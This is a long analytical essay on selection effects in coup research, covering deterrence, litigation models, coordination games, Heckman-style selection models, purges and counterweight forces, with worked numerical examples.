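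### How selection misled students of deterrence

Political scientists had the same problem when they studied military threats. *Selection Effects and Deterrence* (Fearon 2002) explains that selection effects arise when the factors that lead people to create a case also influence its outcome. Fearon's example is a dispute over how often one country can protect another by threatening an aggressor that has already made a hostile move. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 successes in 58 crises, almost 60%. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein examined most of the same crises, accepted only ten as real tests, and found at most two successes.

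Lebow and Stein discarded many crises because they doubted that the two sides seriously intended to fight. If credible threats work best, removing these cases should have raised the success rate, but it fell. Lebow and Stein blamed psychological biases in the leaders who started the crises. Fearon argues that rational leaders would produce the same result. A state that expects its target's protector to fight will start a crisis only if it wants the target badly enough to accept a war, so it has already allowed for the protector's credible threat. A state that expects no resistance may start a crisis in the hope of an easy gain, and even a doubtful threat can make it back down.

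Fearon compares two German decisions. In 1914, German leaders backed Austria against Serbia knowing that Russia might well intervene, and Russia's very credible mobilisation did not stop them. In the 1903 dispute, Germany sent gunboats to make Venezuela pay its debts and expected the United States to stay out. Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war.

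Ten cases is a small sample, and Huth and Russett objected that Lebow and Stein had no fixed rules for judging what leaders intended. But Fearon's logic does not depend on the exact count, and it also applies to coups. Rulers try to make coups harder to organise or carry out, which is called coup-proofing. If a coup-proofing measure deters most plotters, its main effect is to prevent attempts. It may look nearly useless when judged only by the attempts that still happen, as the presidential guard did when it cut success per attempt by only six points. Severe punishment would even appear to raise the success rate, because the few plotters who still acted would have better odds.

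*War Is in the Error Term* (1999) suggests that researchers may become good at predicting crises but will probably predict which ones turn into wars little better than chance. The outcomes of coups may be similarly hard to predict if plotters have already acted on most of what an outside observer could know. But an outcome that is hard to predict need not have even odds. A stranger to Haitian or Venezuelan politics may have no idea which attempts will succeed, even if nearly all of them fail.

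### Why trials may tend towards 50%

A well-known theory of selection concerns which lawsuits go to trial when the parties could settle instead. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) predicted that under certain conditions plaintiffs would win about half of all trials, whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee (2025) explain the reasoning and review later evidence in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*.

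In Priest and Klein's model, each dispute has a position on a line. In a road accident, the position might be how carelessly the defendant drove, and the plaintiff wins if the driving was worse than the law allows. Neither side knows the exact position, so each estimates it with some error. They go to trial only if the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no settlement suits both. This happens when their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than the extra cost of a trial, as a share of the damages.

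Large gaps between the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning occur mostly in close cases. Klerman and Lee give an example in which the two sides' estimates of the driving differ by one standard deviation, a typical disagreement. If the plaintiff's estimate is exactly at the legal limit, the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. If the plaintiff's estimate is well on the defendant's side of the limit, the figures are 2.2% and 0.1%. The parties therefore settle clear cases and take close ones to trial. As both sides estimate the driving more accurately, the cases that still go to trial lie closer to the limit, and about half fall on each side of it.

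Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, finally proved that the 50% limit follows from the model's assumptions. These are demanding, since both sides must have equal amounts at stake, forecast very accurately, and settle whenever a deal would benefit them both. Steven Shavell showed that any win rate is possible in models where one side knows more than the other.

The evidence from real courts is mixed. Joel Waldfogel found that plaintiffs won close to 50% of trials where only about a tenth of cases reached trial, and that their win rate was further from 50% where trials were more common. Most other studies find win rates that differ from 50%. The broader claim, that tried cases differ from settled ones, has much better support. For example, when experts reviewed medical malpractice files, 10% of the claims involving a real medical error had gone to trial, compared with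 23% of the claims without one.

The coup figure might have the same explanation. A colonel who is sure to lose doesn't attempt a coup, and a president who is sure to lose might resign, which would leave only the close contests. The following table compares this explanation with the attempt threshold. In the middle column, plotters act whenever their chance of success is at least 37.5%. In the last column, a rough version of Priest and Klein's idea, coups happen only when the chance is between 45% and 55%, because one side gives way in every clearer case.

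| Chances across opportunities | Plotters act at 37.5% or more | Coups happen only at 45–55% |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor, averaging 20% | 50% | 49.5% |
| Evenly spread, averaging 50% | 69% | 50% |

If both sides avoid fights they expect to lose, the success rate is near 50% for either spread of chances. If only the plotters avoid such fights, the rate depends on the spread, and the 50% in the original example results from the numbers chosen for it.

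Coups fit the one-sided version better. A president usually doesn't know about the plot, so he cannot offer terms, and a colonel who revealed his strength to bargain would risk arrest. A plotter with a 95% chance of success therefore has little reason to settle rather than strike. Some presidents give way before any fighting, but the case may still appear in the record. Ben Hammou and colleagues' list, for example, includes al-Atassi's resignation in Syria.

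The records of individual countries are also evidence against a general pull towards one half. Haiti's 9 successes in 13 attempts could easily happen by chance at even odds, but Zhu reports that Venezuela's plotters failed in all 13 of their attempts. At even odds, a run of 13 attempts would all fail only about once in 8,000 times. Even if all 94 countries on Powell and Thyne's original list had made 13 attempts each at those odds, the chance that any of them would have failed every time is about 1%. The worldwide figure resembles Priest and Klein's prediction, but their theory probably doesn't explain it. Capozza's account also fits Venezuela only if its plotters accepted terrible odds or kept misjudging them.

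### When success depends on who joins

Most of an army's officers take no part in planning a coup and have to choose a side after the attempt begins. If they want to be on the winning side, the plotters' chance of success depends on what officers expect one another to do. The threshold model instead treats that chance as independent of these expectations and assumes a plotter can estimate it before acting.

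The political scientist Naunihal Singh develops this idea in *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000. According to Lawfare's account of the book, Singh compares three ways of thinking about coups: as battles that the stronger force wins, as elections in which officers support the side they prefer, and as coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. In a coordination game, an officer who dislikes the plotters may still join them if he thinks everyone else will.

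This explains why plotters are so keen to capture radio and television stations. According to a review in War on the Rocks, Singh argues that a broadcast should announce that the coup has already won and that the most important commanders support it, rather than argue that the cause is just. Even if the announcement is false, officers who believe it will join, which may make it true. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already changed sides. A public broadcast works better than private messages because it creates common knowledge, meaning that each officer hears it and knows that the others have heard it too. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* traces this part of the argument to Michael Chwe's work on common knowledge.

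Singh also finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often than those led by middle-ranking or junior officers. He attributes this to the generals' influence and connections, which help them shape what other officers expect. Selection could also contribute, because a general usually has a comfortable position to lose, so S is higher for him and he should demand better odds. In the original example, raising S from 0 to 1 raises success per attempt from 50% to 60%, even if generals are no better at organising coups than captains.

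Baker and colleagues model an officer's decision to join a coup. He gains b if he joins and the coup succeeds, loses k if he joins and it fails, and gets nothing if he stays out. He joins if he thinks the chance of success is at least k ÷ (b + k), which is the attempt threshold with S equal to zero. With a gain of 5 and a loss of 3, each officer needs a chance of at least 37.5%, the same as the colonel.

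Now suppose the coup will succeed if at least 40% of officers join. If they all expect the others to join, they all join and the coup succeeds. If they all expect the others to stay in barracks, nobody joins and it fails. Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no officer would gain by changing his mind alone. A plotter's chance of success can therefore be nearly 100% or nearly zero with the same army and president. Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, reaches a similar result for popular uprisings. In his model, a small group uses violence to convince the public that many people oppose the government. The model has one equilibrium in which a revolution may happen and another in which it certainly won't.

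Baker and colleagues choose between such outcomes with a global game, a method in which each officer has slightly different information about the government's strength. An officer who is exactly undecided can't tell whether he is more or less optimistic than his colleagues, so he thinks any share of them, from none to all, is equally likely to join. If the coup needs a share x of the officers, he puts its chance of success at 1 − x. He is undecided when this equals 37.5%, so x is 62.5%. When the differences in information are tiny, coups succeed if they need less than 62.5% of officers and fail if they need more.

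In the threshold model, harsher punishment discouraged plotters but did not change their chances of success. In a coordination game it also lowers those chances, because officers become more reluctant to join. If the loss for joining a failed coup rises from 3 to 5, the cutoff falls from 62.5% to 50%, so a coup that needs 55% of officers would have succeeded before but now fails. As a rough illustration, suppose that harsher punishment cuts every chance in the original example by a fifth, the same proportion as the fall in the cutoff. Plotters then take 2% of opportunities instead of 6%, and succeed in 56% of attempts instead of 60%.

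Baker and colleagues instead assume in their model that a coup attempt happens whenever a successful coup would benefit those who take part, and that the strength of the government affects only the outcome. The success rate then does carry information about governments, contrary to Capozza's conclusion. Neither assumption seems fully realistic, since plotters surely consider both what they would gain and whether they would win.

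In the data that Baker and colleagues use, 376 of 839 country-years with coup activity (45%) saw a success. The Cline Center labels 198 of the 839 cases conspiracies, which never reached an attempt and so could not have succeeded, but Baker and colleagues treat them as attempts that very few people joined. Without them, the success rate is 59%. In the same data, 71 of 82 coups with broad popular support succeeded. This could be because support helps coups to win, or because people rush to support a coup that is already winning.

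Expectations can also form long before a coup begins. Casper and Tyson (2014) argue in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* that large protests help members of the elite coordinate, because a protest reveals how unhappy people are and everyone in the elite can see that the others have noticed. If so, protests should lead to coups more often where the press is free to report them, and Casper and Tyson find that they do. This evidence is only suggestive, since countries with a free press differ from others in many ways, but the prediction is more specific than the familiar idea that unpopular governments are easier to overthrow.

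A government's history can have the opposite effect. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017) models officers who learn from past attempts. If a government has survived one, everyone knows that it is fairly strong, and officers may refuse to join another, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects the others to refuse. The model also allows other equilibria, which seem necessary to explain why Venezuela's officers kept trying after repeated failures.

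This matters for the threshold model mainly because a plotter's confidence can be partly self-fulfilling. Suppose the plotters who overrate every chance by 20 points persuade enough waverers with their boldness to add 10 points to their real chances. They would then succeed in 44% of attempts instead of 34%. Their success rate would still be below the accurate plotters' 50%, but the gap would shrink from 16 points to 6.

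Selection can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose an officer hears that a coup has begun, knows nothing else about it, and will join only if its chance of success is at least 37.5%. If plotters act only when they have at least that chance, he can infer that this attempt has about a 50% chance, so he joins. If plotters took every opportunity, he would put the chance at 20% and stay in barracks, and the coup's actual chance would then fall below 20%. You therefore can't work out how abandoned plots would have fared simply by adding up their chances at the time, because officers who expected reckless coups would have been less willing to join any coup.

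## Statistical studies that model attempts and outcomes together

Researchers cannot observe how a coup would have gone in a year when nobody attempted one. Several have tried to allow for this with a statistical method that the economist James Heckman published in 1979. The standard example is wages, which economists observe only for people who have jobs. If people who would earn little tend not to work, the average wage of workers overstates what the others would earn. Coup researchers apply the method by treating an attempt like having a job and its success like the wage.

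### How a selection model works

The method combines two equations. In studies of coups, each case is usually one country in one year.

attempt score = measured causes of attempts + u

success score = measured causes of success + v

An attempt occurs if the attempt score is above zero. A coup succeeds if the success score is above zero, but the researcher observes the outcome only in country-years with an attempt. Each measured cause, such as national income or military spending, has a weight that the researcher estimates from the data. The terms u and v stand for everything the researcher did not measure, such as a private quarrel between the president and his chief of staff. The correlation between u and v, written ρ, lies between −1 and 1.

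In Heckman's original procedure, the researcher first estimates the chance of an attempt in each country-year. For each attempt that happened, the researcher then uses that chance to estimate how strong the unmeasured push, u, was. On a scale where its standard deviation is 1, u must have averaged about 0.8 if the measured causes gave an even chance of an attempt, and about 2.2 if they gave a 4% chance. The researcher adds this estimate to the outcome equation to see whether surprising attempts succeed more often than expected ones.

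That procedure suits an outcome like a wage, which can take many values. A coup either succeeds or fails, so researchers use a version that Wynand van de Ven and Bernard van Praag described in 1981. Both of its equations are probits, which use a bell curve to turn a score into a probability.

A positive ρ means the unmeasured causes of attempts also help them succeed. Suppose the quarrel leaves the palace guard without a commander, and plotters notice and strike. A researcher who doesn't know about the quarrel sees an unexpected attempt that succeeded. If such cases are typical, the success rate per attempt overstates how often coups would have succeeded in years when nobody attempted one. Strategic selection tends to make ρ positive, because plotters know things about their chances that researchers don't.

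A negative ρ means that the unmeasured causes of attempts are associated with lower odds of success. Officers who learn that the police are about to arrest them, for example, may strike whatever their chances. The success rate per attempt would then understate how often other coups would have succeeded had they been attempted. If ρ is zero, the unmeasured causes of attempts are unrelated to success. This can be true even if plotters choose carefully, as long as the researcher has measured whatever they base their choice on.

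Even a clearly positive ρ would not prove that plotters calculate their odds. For example, unpaid soldiers might revolt out of anger and win because other unpaid soldiers refuse to stop them.

### Why the model needs a variable that affects only attempts

Suppose that coup attempts in rich countries are rare and usually fail. Wealth may help governments defeat coups, or the unmeasured factors behind these unexpected attempts may be associated with poor odds of success, which would make ρ negative. If wealth appears in both the attempt and outcome equations, only the exact shape of the assumed bell curve can separate the two explanations, and there is no good reason to trust that shape for coups.

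A variable that affects attempts but not outcomes would solve the problem. In the earlier example of the colonel, a lighter punishment leads to more attempts and lowers the success rate from 50% to 43%, although the odds for each opportunity stay the same. A researcher who saw both changes could infer that the extra attempts had poorer odds, and therefore that plotters had been picking the better opportunities.

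When plotters base their decision on expected success, it is hard to find a variable that affects whether they attempt a coup but not whether it succeeds. Anything that changes their real chances changes outcomes too, so the variable has to change what they stand to gain or lose. But punishment, pay and grievances also matter to the officers who must choose a side once the coup begins. In Baker and colleagues' model, lighter punishment makes those officers more willing to join, which makes the coup more likely to succeed.

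A grievance that matters only to the plotters, such as a colonel's missed promotion, might work better. But it is hard to find out about missed promotions that did not lead to coups. Powell, one of the compilers of the Powell and Thyne list, notes in his doctoral thesis *Coups and Conflict* (2012) that the international press rarely reports pay cuts or forced resignations in the army. Researchers tend to learn of them only after a coup.

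### Which conditions deter coups and which defeat them

Powell describes his analysis as the first to separate the onset of coups from their outcome in a large sample of countries. It covers 151 states from the early 1960s to 2008 and counts each country-year once, even if it had several attempts. The main model has 5,002 country-years, of which 231 (4.6%) had an attempt. The table gives the estimates for military funding and for forces that can act as rivals to the regular army, such as a presidential guard.

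| Change | Chance of an attempt in a given year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per soldier rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile | falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | falls |
| Armoured vehicles per soldier rise by the same step | falls by 31% | no clear change |
| Paramilitary share of all forces rises by the same step | no clear change | falls by 31% |
| An index of rival forces rises by the same step | no clear change | falls from 69% to 36% |
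| More separate ground forces | no clear change | falls from 77% to 22% |

Rival forces were associated with far fewer successes but not with clearly fewer attempts. Plotters who weigh their chances should produce nearly the opposite pattern. In the threshold model, a new presidential guard prevented most attempts but lowered the success rate only slightly. If real plotters hardly respond to an obstacle as large as the one Powell estimates, they may be badly misjudging their chances. Alternatively, rulers may build up rival forces where they already expect a coup, which would hide a deterrent effect.

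The estimates for rival forces are also weak. Each is significant only at the 10% level, so if the forces made no difference, an effect this large would still appear in up to one sample in ten. The estimate for the index is based on only 83 country-years with attempts.

Spending per soldier raises a different problem for the threshold model. The model predicts that officers in a well-funded army will attempt fewer coups, because they have more to lose, and that their attempts will succeed more often, because they will act only when the odds are better. Powell finds that they do attempt fewer coups, but that their attempts succeed less often. His explanation is that generous funding gives the military as a whole a reason to resist a coup, which fits the view of coups as coordination games.

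Powell does not report ρ or test whether it differs from zero. His main model lists the same variables for attempts and outcomes, so any correction for selection depends largely on the assumption that the errors are normally distributed. He also labels the results as logistic regressions in the notes below them, although he describes a probit selection model in the text. His estimates therefore can't show how much strategic selection raises the success rate.

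The value of ρ depends on which variables a researcher includes. Higher spending per soldier makes attempts both rarer and less likely to succeed. If a researcher leaves it out, its effects become part of u and v and raise ρ, even if plotters don't weigh their chances. Powell shows a similar problem with national income. When he leaves out spending per soldier, a fall in income from the 80th to the 20th percentile seems to raise the chance of an attempt from 2.2% to 3.5%, but income has no clear effect once he includes spending.

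Powell illustrates his argument with Zaire, where Mobutu Sese Seko surrounded the regular army with rival forces and ruled for more than thirty years. A 1996 study for the US Army War College concluded that these forces had not prevented coup attempts but had kept them from succeeding. Powell points out that the study counts plots that nobody carried out as attempts. The rival forces may therefore have deterred Zairean plotters from acting, although Powell's worldwide estimates provide little evidence of such an effect.

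The results also change with the sample. Powell's article of the same year, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, uses a selection model for 1961 to 2000 and finds that both rival forces and generous funding deter coups. Jin (2024), in *Coup-proofing*, reports that in the article paramilitary forces reduce both attempts and successes, but the number of separate ground forces has no significant effect on either. In the thesis, that number has the largest estimated effect on success of any measure of rival forces. Jin also reports that later research by Erica De Bruin agrees with the thesis that rival forces do not seem to prevent attempts but do make them less likely to succeed.

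Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, expected that dividing the armed forces would lower the risk of coups until there were about two equally strong organisations, after which the risk might rise again. Data for 1975 to 1999 strongly supported this U-shaped relationship for coup attempts but not for coup outcomes.

Plotters who weigh their chances could produce this pattern. They would avoid acting where a rival force was likely to stop them, and the attempts they did make would have similar odds of success whatever the structure of the army. But finding no effect on outcomes is only weak evidence for this explanation. The study could easily have missed a real effect, because its estimate for outcomes uses only country-years with an attempt.

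### Zhu's models and the 50% threshold

Zhu uses Powell and Thyne's extended list to compare types of regime. Military regimes make up 5.6% of country-years since 1950 but had more than 22% of the coups. Regimes with a dominant party make up 22.6% of country-years and had 16.7% of the coups. Attempts per country-year were therefore about five times as common under military rule as under dominant-party rule, yet Zhu reports success rates of around 50% across regime types.

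Zhu takes this contrast as a sign that plotters act only when the odds look favourable. Plotters who shared a threshold for making an attempt could produce it, but it would also appear if regime type affected how often officers wanted to rebel but not who won.

Zhu uses the gain from success and the loss from failure to derive the minimum chance of success that plotters need before they act. Because nobody can measure either amount, Zhu treats them as roughly equal, so plotters need a chance above 50%. The lack of measurements doesn't justify that assumption. If the loss is twice the gain, the threshold is 67%, and if it is half the gain, the threshold is 33%.

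The derivation also leaves out what happens to plotters who wait. In one of Zhu's examples, Idi Amin overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971, when Obote was trying to remove him from his command. If success would have been as good for Amin as failure would have been bad, and losing his command would have been half as bad as failure, his threshold would have been 25%. *Electoral Reversals*, a study of why some coups lead to elections, accounts for the consequences of waiting by giving plotters a separate payoff for doing nothing.

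A threshold of 50% also fits the observed success rate poorly. If all plotters required better than even odds and judged them correctly, more than half of their attempts would succeed. The rate would be 60% if chances were spread as in the colonel's example, and 75% if they were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Zhu replies that the observed rate of 49.9% is only an average, and that irrational or frightened plotters may accept worse odds. This is reasonable, but a 50% threshold with enough such exceptions could fit almost any success rate.

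The assumption of equal stakes causes a further problem for the selection model. If gains and costs always cancel out, only the perceived chance of success can affect the decision to act. A variable could then change attempts without changing outcomes only if it made plotters misjudge their chances.

Zhu's working paper includes the number of previous coups in the attempt equation but not the outcome equation, on the grounds that past coups may not directly affect a new one. In Little's model, however, they do, because a government that has survived a coup looks strong. The variable's estimated effect on attempts is also unstable. Other things being equal, countries with more previous coups had slightly fewer attempts in the working paper but more in a later draft of Zhu's doctoral thesis, *Leadership Transitions and Survival*.

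Unlike Powell's thesis, Zhu's studies report ρ. The working paper's estimate is 0.709, but it is so uncertain that a correlation at least this strong would appear in about 45% of samples even if the true value were zero. Zhu's thesis draft estimates ρ at 0.898 (significant at the 1% level) when the attempt equation includes the number of previous coups, and at 0.386 (significant only at the 10% level) when it includes the time since the last coup instead.

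All three estimates are positive, as strategic selection predicts. But the correlation falls by more than half when Zhu measures a country's history of coups differently. The models in the draft also omit military spending, which in Powell's estimates affects both attempts and success. Part of the correlation may therefore come from badly funded armies rather than careful plotters.

The value of ρ also affects what the draft concludes about regimes. It estimates that the yearly chance of an attempt is 7 percentage points higher under military rule than under a dominant party, and that attempts against military regimes are more likely to succeed, even though the recorded success rates are similar. Because attempts are common under military rule, they need less of a push from unmeasured factors to occur. If those factors also help coups succeed, as a positive ρ implies, attempts under military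 rule get less help from them, so the underlying odds must be better to produce the same success rate. With ρ at zero, most of the estimated difference in success would disappear.

These estimates appear in the draft thesis but not in the finished version in the University of Essex repository, although both are dated September 2024. The finished version of *Leadership Transitions and Survival* replaces the chapter on coup selection with one on autocoups, in which leaders stay in office beyond their legal term. That chapter models attempts but has no equation for outcomes. Of the 83 autocoups in its dataset, 64 (77%) succeeded, probably because a sitting leader already has many of the advantages that a coup plotter must gain.

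### Assassinations as a natural experiment

In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken study assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004 and compare what happened after leaders died with what happened after they survived. They do not model the decision to attack. They argue that once an attack is under way, whether the leader dies is largely a matter of chance. In November 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking.

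If chance decides whether an assassination attempt kills a leader, countries whose leaders died were similar on average, before the attempt, to countries whose leaders survived, so any later difference between the two groups is probably due to the death. Jones and Olken find that the assassination of an autocrat tends to move a country towards democracy.

This design can measure the effects of a successful attack, but not the odds of attacks that nobody made. Suppose that 100 people think about shooting a leader. Eighty give up because tight security would leave them only a 2% chance of success. The other 20 find a gap in the security that gives them a 25% chance, and they attack. On average, five succeed. Comparing those five cases with the 15 failures can show how a leader's death affects a country, because the same kind of opportunity led to both. But the 25% success rate doesn't show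 what chance the 80 who gave up would have had. If all 100 had attacked, only about seven would have succeeded.

The method would work less well for coups, because chance plays a smaller part in them. A coup's success depends on how many units join it and, if Powell's estimates are right, on the forces that oppose it. Governments that fall to coups therefore probably differed beforehand from those that survive them, and comparing the two groups would mix those differences with the effects of the coup.

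### From attempts to opportunities

None of these studies reliably shows how coups would have gone in the years when nobody attempted one. If every country-year counts as one opportunity, the success rate per opportunity is about 2%. Calculating this rate doesn't require a selection model, but the rate is low partly because people so rarely attempt coups. A selection model could also estimate what the success rate would be if somebody attempted a coup in every country-year.

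Zhu does not report that rate, but a rough calculation shows how much it depends on ρ. Suppose that attempts occur in 4% of country-years, that half of them succeed, and that all country-years have the same values for the measured causes. Suppose also that u and v follow bell curves, as the probit version assumes. The table gives the results for Zhu's three estimates of ρ, for zero, and for one negative value. A country-year is winnable if an attempt in it would have succeeded.

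| Correlation (ρ) | Success rate if somebody tried in every country-year | Share of winnable country-years in which somebody tried |
|---|---|---|
| −0.386 | 80% | 2.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 4% |
| 0.386 | 20% | 10% |
| 0.709 | 6% | 31% |
| 0.898 | 3% | 71% |

All five rows are consistent with the same record, in which attempts are rare and half of them succeed. Zhu's own estimates range from 3% to 20%, and whether the model gives the highest or the lowest depends on how the attempt equation measures past coups.

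The estimate of 0.898 has the strongest statistical support of the three, but it implies that somebody attempted a coup in 71% of the country-years in which one would have succeeded. This is implausible because it means officers seldom passed up a coup they could win, whether out of loyalty, contentment or respect for the constitution. Many democracies have generals who could probably seize the capital but leave the government alone for decades. A lower correlation seems more likely, but none of these studies shows how much lower.

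Even a precise estimate of ρ would not make the calculation reliable, because the calculation extends the bell curves to the 96% of country-years with no outcome to check them against. It also assumes that each country-year holds exactly one opportunity for an attempt and that the odds of success would stay the same if attempts became common, although officers might be less willing to join reckless coups.

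Arrests also complicate the attempt equation, because a country-year in which the police broke up a serious conspiracy counts as having no attempt, just like a year in which nobody plotted. The equation therefore reflects both plotters' decisions and police work. If the police usually catch the conspiracies with the best chance of winning, ρ could be close to zero or even negative, even if every plotter chose the moment carefully.

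## What governments stop before it starts

Suppose 100 conspiracies are ready to act. Half are small and careless, with a 30% chance of success each, and half are large and well organised, with a 70% chance. If the police catch nobody, 50 of the 100 succeed. The table shows what happens if the police arrest 50 of the groups first.

| Groups arrested | Attempts that still happen | Successes | Success per attempt |
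|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 small, 50 large | 50 | 50% |
| 40 small, 10 large | 10 small, 40 large | 31 | 62% |
| 10 small, 40 large | 40 small, 10 large | 19 | 38% |

The arrests prevent 19 successful coups in one case and 31 in the other, but they move the success rate in opposite directions. When police mainly catch amateurs, the success rate rises, which makes the government look easier to overthrow.

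Large conspiracies are also harder to keep secret. Suppose each recruit has a 5% chance of informing the police. A group of ten then stays secret 60% of the time, and a group of forty 13% of the time. If ten men who reach the palace win 20% of the time and forty win 70%, the small group has a 12% chance overall of taking power and the large group 9%. Sensible plotters will keep the group small, so the attempts that happen succeed 20% of the time rather than 70%. Fear of informers can therefore lower the success rate by changing which groups form, separately from any effect of arrests.

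### When rulers purge their officers

Rulers also dismiss officers who might later plot against them. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that dictators purge when a coup is unlikely to succeed, so a purge may not be a sign that the ruler is in danger.

A purge can provoke the coup it is meant to prevent. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Within 17 hours the army had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif. A ruler who already fears a coup would take a large risk by dismissing popular generals.

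Sudduth models this as a game with two periods. A coup now would succeed with probability p₁. Without a purge, a coup later would succeed with probability p₂. A purge of strength c cuts the later probability to p₂ ÷ (1 + c) but has no effect on the present one, because dismissed officers keep their friends in the barracks for a while. The officers strike at once if their chance now is better than their chance later. The strongest purge they will tolerate is therefore

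c = p₂ ÷ p₁ − 1

If the officers' chance of success is 20% now and would recover to 50% next year, the ruler can choose c = 1.5. That keeps next year's chance at 20%, so the officers gain nothing by striking first. If their chance is 50% now and would fall to 20% next year, they will strike whether or not the ruler purges anyone. The ruler therefore has an opportunity to purge when the officers are temporarily weak, provided the purge is worth the trouble.

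Sudduth expects officers to be weak just after a successful coup because it has shown everyone that enough of the army supports the new leader. Potential opponents then hesitate to join a second coup. As months pass, they can no longer be sure that the leader has the same support, and the chances of a second coup succeeding recover.

To test this, Sudduth used news reports to record purges by 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003. A dismissal or demotion counted if the officer was popular with colleagues, had criticised the ruler's policies or was suspected of plotting. Purges occurred in about 10% of the 3,200 leader-years. The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators* explains that some researchers count a purge only if the victims go to prison or die, so they might find fewer.

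The results fit the theory. Compared with other dictators, those who had taken power in a coup began their rule with about a third of the odds of being ousted in a coup and about three times the odds of purging officers. The difference in coup risk was statistically clear for about three years, and the difference in purges for about six. Sudduth left out cases where dictators punished men who had fought for the old government, so such punishment does not explain the difference in purges.

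Sudduth also estimated each ruler's yearly risk of losing power to a coup and compared it with the median for that country. Each percentage point of extra risk was associated with 7% to 10% lower odds of a purge. The effect is modest because a typical ruler's risk was below 3% a year.

This measure doesn't quite match the theory, which concerns the chance that a coup would succeed if officers tried one. The yearly risk of losing power also depends on how often they try. If officers could easily take the palace but were content, that risk would be low even though a coup would be likely to succeed. The data therefore give firmer support to the claim that rulers purge when successful coups are rare than to the claim that they purge when coups would fail.

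The odds of a purge were also about twice as high after a failed coup. Failed coups may encourage purges by showing that the ruler is strong, which would fit Sudduth's argument, but they also give the ruler good reason to be afraid. Powell, Smith and Chacha (2019) add in *Failed coups, democratization, and authoritarian entrenchment* that a failed coup reveals the ruler's opponents and provides an excuse to remove them, along with people who had nothing to do with the coup.

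A purge is therefore poor evidence of a serious plot. On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's highest-ranking general, for unspecified violations of law and political discipline (Sudduth 2026, *Double-Edged Swords*). If the theory is right, the announcement is better evidence that Xi Jinping expected no dangerous reaction from the army than that Zhang had planned anything.

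Under this theory, purges could raise or lower the success rate. Rulers leave strong officers alone, so coups with good odds go ahead, which raises the rate. But purges also stop weak officers from recovering, which lowers the rate by preventing coups that would have had good odds later. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge*, find that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who have more bargaining power and better connections than those who came later. The two studies are compatible if rulers target the elites who threaten them most and purge them when the risk of a coup is lowest.

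Purges can also add attempts to the record by provoking them. In Sudduth's model they never do, because the ruler knows exactly how much the officers will tolerate. Real rulers can misjudge this, as Sharif evidently did. In Sudan, Gaafar Nimeiry dismissed three of the officers who had helped him take power in 1969. One of them, Major el Atta, organised a coup against him, which failed because other officers refused to join. Dismissed officers have less to lose, so they will act with a lower chance of success. In Sudduth's data the odds of a successful coup were about 1.5 times as high in years with a purge, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

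### Guards and militias that resist coups

Some rulers leave the army's officers in place and build rival forces, also called counterweights, to stop them from seizing power. Rulers control these forces separately from the army and usually station them near the palace. Arrests keep plots out of the record of coup attempts, whereas counterweights mainly change how the recorded attempts end.

De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, finds that counterweights make coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less common, as Powell also found in his thesis. The odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new counterweight. De Bruin later expanded the study into a book covering 110 countries over fifty years. In *6+1 Questions*, De Bruin (2021) writes that many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who built counterweights and survived, so those studies could not show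 whether the counterweights were the reason.

Counterweights could work by making a coup harder to organise or by resisting it once it starts. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Powell expected them to hinder organisation, because commanders of separate forces rarely meet and so have fewer chances to plot together. But according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, De Bruin studied sixteen attempts in detail, twelve of which failed, and found that resistance mattered much more. A presidential guard has a strong reason to fight, since a new ruler may disband it.

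This helps to explain why counterweights affect whether coups succeed but not how often they are attempted. Obstacles to organising would stop many plots before launch, but resistance comes only afterwards, and plotters may underestimate it. The other likely reason is that counterweights cause resentment. *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, a Hamilton College interview with De Bruin, describes how they can anger the regular army and provoke new attempts.

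The earlier example of the colonel shows how resentment can cancel the deterrent effect. Suppose a new guard halves every plotter's chance of success, and resentment of it makes doing nothing half as bad as a failed coup (S falls from 0 to −1.5). The threshold for acting also halves, from 37.5% to 18.75%. The same plotters act, about 15% of those with an opportunity, but they succeed 25% of the time instead of 50%. If they resent the guard even more, there will be more attempts than there were without it.

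The ruler still gains in this example, because successful coups fall by half. He would be worse off only if attempts more than doubled. That could happen in the first year, when the army already resents the new force but the force is not yet ready to fight.

De Bruin also finds that new militias and new intelligence services raise the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, but that new presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect. The book's case studies only partly fit this pattern. Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police successfully and Mali's militia fared badly, as the statistics would suggest, but Ghana's presidential guard also fared badly.

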